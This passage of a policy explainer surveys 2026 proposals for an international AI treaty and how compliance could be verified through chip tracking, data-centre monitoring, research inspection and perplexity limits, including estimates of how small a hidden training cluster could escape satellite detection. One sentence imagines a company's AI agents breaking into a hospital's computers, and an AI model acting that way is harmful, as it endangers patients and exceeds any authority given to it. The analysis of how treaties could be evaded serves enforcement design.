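According to Uuk, Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI, and three campaign groups asked EU leaders in November to support it. The name echoes the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators and makes recommendations without legal force. A board with the same powers could warn governments about a dangerous trend but could not order a developer to change its plans.

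The EU is also renewing its push for a global pact. Uuk summarises a Financial Times report that the EU hopes Donald Trump will be easier to persuade after the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, partly because voters were worried about AI and data centres. Henna Virkkunen said the EU was raising the issue in the G7, the G20 and the UN. The EU's main complaint is that competition pushes companies to release powerful models without enough safety testing, so a pact would probably affect release first.

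The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, wants to go much further. Its draft treaty of November 2025 would halt work towards superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, until developers could build it safely. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists the treaty's thresholds. Countries would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP. They would monitor smaller training runs from 10^22 FLOP, and any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, the number in two standard servers. Training DeepSeek-V3 took more than three times the compute the ban would allow.

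The MIRI treaty would restrict research too, because better algorithms could otherwise make up for limits on computing power. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) explains that OpenAI and Anthropic would have to stop research on frontier capabilities but could continue to serve their existing models. Two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed would leave companies more freedom, banning training only above 10^27 FLOP and requiring a licence above 10^25.

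| Proposal | What a company could no longer decide alone |
|---|---|
| Leaders' call of September 2026, if governments made it law | Whether to test a model before release, and whether to admit independent evaluators |
| Singapore's framework convention | Nothing at first; later agreements could limit what autonomous systems may do |
| Canada's Technology Stability Board | Nothing, unless governments gave it powers over companies |
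| The EU's global pact | Probably how much testing a model needs before release |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Whether to train a model above 10^24 FLOP, which AI research to do and where to keep its chips |

### Washington and Beijing

Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that the United States would reject any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). He repeated his opposition to global regulation at a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that he warned regulation could hamper innovation. His administration also worries that China would keep developing AI if the United States stopped.

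In Shenzhen, Xi Jinping instead urged the United States and China to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). China has its own reasons to favour coordination. Its developers are about seven months behind American companies, so a limit on the most capable models would restrict those companies first. But a treaty would probably require China to let foreign inspectors into its data centres, and it is not publicly known to have offered this.

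Direct talks between the US and Chinese governments have produced more than the UN has. During Xi's visit to Washington in September, they agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but that some experts considered these steps important. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

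The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the dialogue would let the US and China share methods for testing advanced models. A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The channel would be useful if, for example, an American company's agents broke into a Chinese hospital's computers. But a government can only pass on a warning if it knows about the incident, and neither government has announced a new duty for companies to report one.

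After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should be launched "without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes a wider agreement on "minimum guardrails", but human involvement in military decisions was the only specific guardrail in Bessent's account. That promise concerns how armed forces use AI and does not limit what OpenAI or DeepSeek may train or sell. The two leaders were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

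The change in Congress may help the EU less than it hopes. Congress can pass laws on AI, but the president negotiates treaties, which then need the support of two-thirds of the senators voting. The UN has little power to force an agreement. Nighat Dad, who has served on a UN panel on AI, says in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that "the brakes sit with a handful of AI companies" and the governments that host them.

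### How a treaty reaches a chemical plant

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, shows how a treaty can reach private companies. It has 193 member states, and international inspectors visit ordinary commercial plants under it. Suppose a company in Texas makes 250 tonnes of phosgene a year. Armies used phosgene as a poison gas in the First World War, but it is also an ingredient in plastics, so the convention restricts it without banning it. The rules reach the company in five steps:

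1. Congress passed a law in 1998 that applies the convention's duties to American companies.
2. The company makes more than 30 tonnes a year, so it must declare its production to the Commerce Department. The bureau that handles these declarations is the one that runs export controls.
3. The US government sends the information to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, in The Hague.
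4. Because the plant makes more than 200 tonnes, the organisation may select it for an inspection, with at least 120 hours' notice.
5. Inspectors spend up to 24 hours checking that the plant matches its declaration and shows no sign of making banned chemicals. The company can shield unrelated trade secrets.

If the owner refuses to let inspectors in, American officials can ask a judge for a warrant. The convention also lets inspectors interview staff, and any member can request a short-notice "challenge inspection" of any site in another member state. Scher notes that no member has ever requested such an inspection, and that members have no right to refuse one. Congress nevertheless allowed the president to refuse any inspection that might threaten national security.

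An AI treaty could copy much of this. The hypothetical San Francisco laboratory would declare its data centres and large training runs to the Commerce Department, and international inspectors would check some of them. The chemical convention also restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that have not joined. Members of an AI treaty could restrict trade in advanced chips in the same way, which would give other countries a strong reason to join.

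The comparison with the Chemical Weapons Convention fails in several ways. A chemical inspector can take a sample and identify what is in it, but no test can establish everything a model can do. The convention's thresholds still work because a tonne of phosgene is as dangerous now as it was in 1997, whereas a given amount of computing power produces a more capable model every year. A thief can also copy stolen model weights without limit, which is impossible with stolen phosgene.

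The politics were also easier. By the 1990s the United States and Russia had already agreed to destroy most of their chemical weapons, and the American chemical industry supported the convention because poison gas was not part of its business. By contrast, several AI companies openly aim to build superintelligence, and governments see advanced AI as a source of wealth and military power. Even with these advantages, the convention did not stop every violation. Syria joined in 2013, and the organisation's investigators later found that the Syrian air force had used chemical weapons after that.

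### Locating chips and monitoring data centres

Most proposals for verifying an AI treaty start with chips, because training a leading model takes thousands of them and very few companies can make them. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. Inspectors at a few dozen factories could therefore record each new chip and track it to a registered data centre. If a factory refused to cooperate, governments could stop its supplies.

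Chips that companies have already bought are harder to trace. Epoch AI has linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, but that about a million would remain unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip also does not reveal where it is. Epoch AI identified the buildings that house just 15% of the total, though it looked only for large sites.

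Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out what the chips are being used for. They could live on site, install cameras, and measure power use and network traffic. They could also ask a company to repeat part of a declared training run and check whether the result is the same. If they still had doubts, they could switch the chips off and check that they stayed off. Koopmanschap and Barten think these methods would be technically sufficient for data centres that inspectors can enter, because shutdown remains available as a last resort.

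Companies and governments would not want foreign inspectors to see their secrets. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose putting a device on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. The device converts all the data that passes into a "hash", a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. The inspector receives only the fingerprints. An optical splitter gives the operator a copy of the signal sent to the inspector, so the operator can confirm that it contains nothing else.

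Later, the inspector picks fingerprints at random, and the operator must produce the original data for a secure facility to check. If the operator has misreported one record in a thousand, the chance that 3,200 random checks will catch at least one false record is:

1 − (1 − 0.001)^3,200 ≈ 96%

If an operator falsified only one record in ten thousand, the inspector would need to make about 32,000 checks to have the same chance of catching them. But the device monitors only the cables. A secret training run could still take place inside the building, and an employee could carry the results out on a disk, so the site would also need guards. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months.

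Building the monitoring into the chips would take much longer. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 such mechanisms and finds that the ones a treaty would need most are the least developed. Software can already recognise AI training in cooperative data centres with about 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who try to disguise their work. A tamper-resistant meter that counts a chip's operations would take between 18 months and four years to develop, and it would take about four more years before enough chips had one. If work started in January 2027, the meters would become widespread between mid-2032 and the start of 2035.

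### Inspecting research

Scher lists 28 ways to check whether anyone is doing research that a treaty forbids. Some apply to known companies, such as automated reviews of their code, statements signed by at least five employees from different divisions, and resident inspectors like those at nuclear power plants. Others are meant to find secret projects, including interviews, search warrants, sting operations and payments to whistleblowers. A US scheme offers financial whistleblowers 10–30% of the money the government collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

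Algorithmic research is hard to monitor because good ideas often take little equipment to develop. Scher cites a study which found that about half of the algorithmic improvements behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took fewer than eight H100 chips to develop. That is below the 16-chip level at which monitoring would begin under MIRI's own treaty. However, many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret group would eventually need more chips to test its ideas, which would make it easier to detect.

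Scher suggests that tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, which is a fairly small number to monitor. Scher also guesses that making the research illegal would cut the effort put into it to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, but calls this figure speculative. The figure also assumes that people do the research. AI systems are taking over more of the work, and they are much easier to copy and hide than a team of scientists, though monitoring them raises fewer objections about rights.

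Some of Scher's options would raise serious objections if applied to human researchers. They include monitoring software on work devices, lie detectors and official review of papers before publication, and Scher acknowledges that some may prove undesirable. An American court might well reject compulsory review of scientific papers as a restriction on free speech. A treaty that required only safety tests before release would need none of these measures, which is a strong practical argument for the more modest proposals.

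### The enforcement breaking point

The hardest part of verification is finding hidden chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites can reliably spot a data centre with about 10,000 H100s, because it draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling towers, which look out of place on a building of only 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hotel or hospital, and one with 100 fits into a shipping container. In one test, an automated classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones.

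Koopmanschap and Barten call the level at which a method of enforcement stops working its "enforcement breaking point". For satellites, this is about 10,000 H100s if nobody tries to conceal the site. The estimate rests on a single analysis of public information, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites. But a government that tried to hide a site might be able to conceal 10,000 to 100,000 chips there.

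The breaking point matters because the computing power needed for any given capability keeps falling. Suppose a dangerous ability takes 10^26 FLOP of training this year, and better algorithms cut that to a third every year. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second. Running at 40% of that speed for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds), one chip performs:

10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3.1 × 10^21 operations

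A secret project would therefore need 10^26 ÷ (3.1 × 10^21), or about 32,000 chips, in the first year.

| Year | Compute needed (FLOP) | H100s needed for a 90-day run | Chance of finding an unconcealed site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^26 | 32,000 | Good |
| 2 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 11,000 | Good, but close to the breaking point |
| 3 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3,600 | Much lower |
| 4 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1,200 | Low |
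| 5 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 400 | Low |
| 6 | 4.1 × 10^23 | 130 | Very low |

In this example, satellites stop being reliable shortly after the second year begins. A group could fall below the limit of reliable satellite detection even sooner by training for a year instead of 90 days, which would take only about 7,900 chips at the start. A million missing chips, each as fast as an H100, would be enough for about thirty 90-day projects in the first year.

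A treaty could still work after two years. If inspectors controlled all new chips from the day it began, a secret project could use only chips hidden beforehand and could not easily replace those that broke. The decline in the number of chips needed also depends on research, so restricting research could slow it. Chip controls and research restrictions therefore support each other, although the research restrictions are harder to check. Delaying a treaty would make it harder to enforce. In this example, by the fifth year a secret project would need only hundreds of chips instead of tens of thousands, and inspectors would find so few chips harder to detect.

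### How a halt would end

Few governments would accept a halt without knowing how it could end. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) surveyed treaties on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, warships and the environment, and found that none set criteria for deciding when it had achieved its purpose and could end. Their exit terms mainly covered countries that wanted to leave early.

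Finke assumes a limit on training compute that governments would raise in stages, and considers several ways to decide when to raise it. A fixed expiry date is easy to check, but companies that expected the limit to lapse could spend the last months preparing for a burst of training. A council of experts could judge whether AI had become safe enough, but governments might disagree with its judgement or its view of which risks matter most. Finke recommends combining the two in a treaty that sets a fixed initial period, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limit.

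Countries could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances, such as an outsider catching up. Finke recommends four months' notice, about the time it took to build the fastest-constructed frontier data centre so far. That is short for a treaty, though similar to the notice in the Council of Europe convention. But a company with idle chips in a monitored data centre would not have to build anything, so it could plan its next model during the four months and start training the day the notice ran out.

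### Limits that companies would set together

Some company leaders now say they want to slow down together. In September 2026 Dario Amodei called on developers to "pace the frontier" by slowing development until safety work and independent oversight catch up. Stokel-Walker reports that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, backed the idea but did not help work out the details.

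Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a more specific proposal on 30 November. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they want laboratories to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

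The measure they suggested, from OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, is perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts text. Suppose a model reads a two-word sentence and gives the first word that actually appears a probability of 1/2 and the second a probability of 1/8. Its perplexity is:

(1/2 × 1/8)^(−1/2) = 4

A perplexity of four means that, on average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely words each time. A better model has a lower perplexity. Perplexity is practical for an agreement because it is a single number, takes little computation and is available during training.

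Jared Kaplan of Anthropic responded on 4 December by publishing the company's own figures and offering to collaborate, but he objected to the measure. He argued that it misses much of what makes models capable, since the three Claude models predicted text about equally well but differed in their abilities. He also argued that it is easy to game and would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. A company could stop the first stage just short of the limit and use the rest of its computing power for reinforcement learning, producing a much more capable model with the same official score.

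These are good reasons not to use perplexity alone, but they don't rule out shared limits. An agreement could combine perplexity with tests of the finished model, as Anthropic suggests. The larger weakness is that a laboratory could leave the agreement if it fell behind. Competition law may also prevent rivals from agreeing to hold back products unless a government allows it. A statute or treaty could solve both problems, and its drafters could start from the companies' proposals.

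### Cheating, incumbents and power

Critics of a treaty argue that nobody could verify it, so honest countries would comply while others secretly broke it. The evidence partly supports them, since inspectors could not rule out a well-hidden site with tens of thousands of chips, and research restrictions would be even harder to check. But a treaty could be useful even if some violations went undetected. Ansari argues that monitoring equipment only has to reveal tampering, not prevent it, as nuclear inspectors' seals do. A government considering a secret project would also have to trust hundreds of engineers not to report it in exchange for a reward or asylum. These arguments are convincing for projects as large as today's frontier training runs, but become weaker as the necessary computing power falls.

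Detecting violations is also only useful if they have consequences. Koopmanschap and Barten do not specify how countries should respond to a violation, and Finke assumes that a great power would comply mainly to protect its reputation. The United States and China could threaten each other with trade restrictions or a return to unrestricted training, but neither can fine the other.

A treaty could also protect the companies that are already ahead. Under MIRI's draft, OpenAI and Anthropic could keep selling models that took far more than 10^24 FLOP to train, while a new competitor could not legally train its own. Supporters can reply that the leaders would lose their main advantage, the ability to build the next model first, and that customers could still choose between existing models, including open-weight ones. That choice would limit the leaders' power to raise prices, but no one could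 overtake them. The objection is therefore sound against a halt, unless governments also regulated prices or access. It is much weaker against compulsory testing if the requirement applies only above a level of computing power that few new companies reach.

Countries that are behind have the same worry, since a halt would preserve America's lead over China and China's over almost everyone else. The September statement by world leaders says oversight should not widen the gap in access to AI's benefits, and Balakrishnan wanted all states to have a meaningful stake, not only those with the most advanced models. A treaty could offer members access to existing models in return for giving up the right to train their own, much as the nuclear non-proliferation treaty promises access to peaceful nuclear technology.

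The last objection is that enforcement would give too much power to whoever controls it. An authority that could switch off any large group of chips, read companies' code and question researchers could use those powers against political opponents or commercial rivals. Some designs reduce this danger. Cankaya and colleagues' device would keep a company's data from the inspector, and other proposals would have several countries hold the keys to each other's AI infrastructure. But shared keys would not protect researchers from surveillance by their own governments.

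However, power over AI is already concentrated. A few companies decide what to train, and in June 2026 the US Commerce Secretary took two models offline worldwide with a letter that gave no reasons. Such decisions could be less arbitrary under a treaty with published thresholds and a right of appeal. But leaving them to a secretive international body would make the problem worse, because voters in any one country would find it very hard to remove the people in charge.
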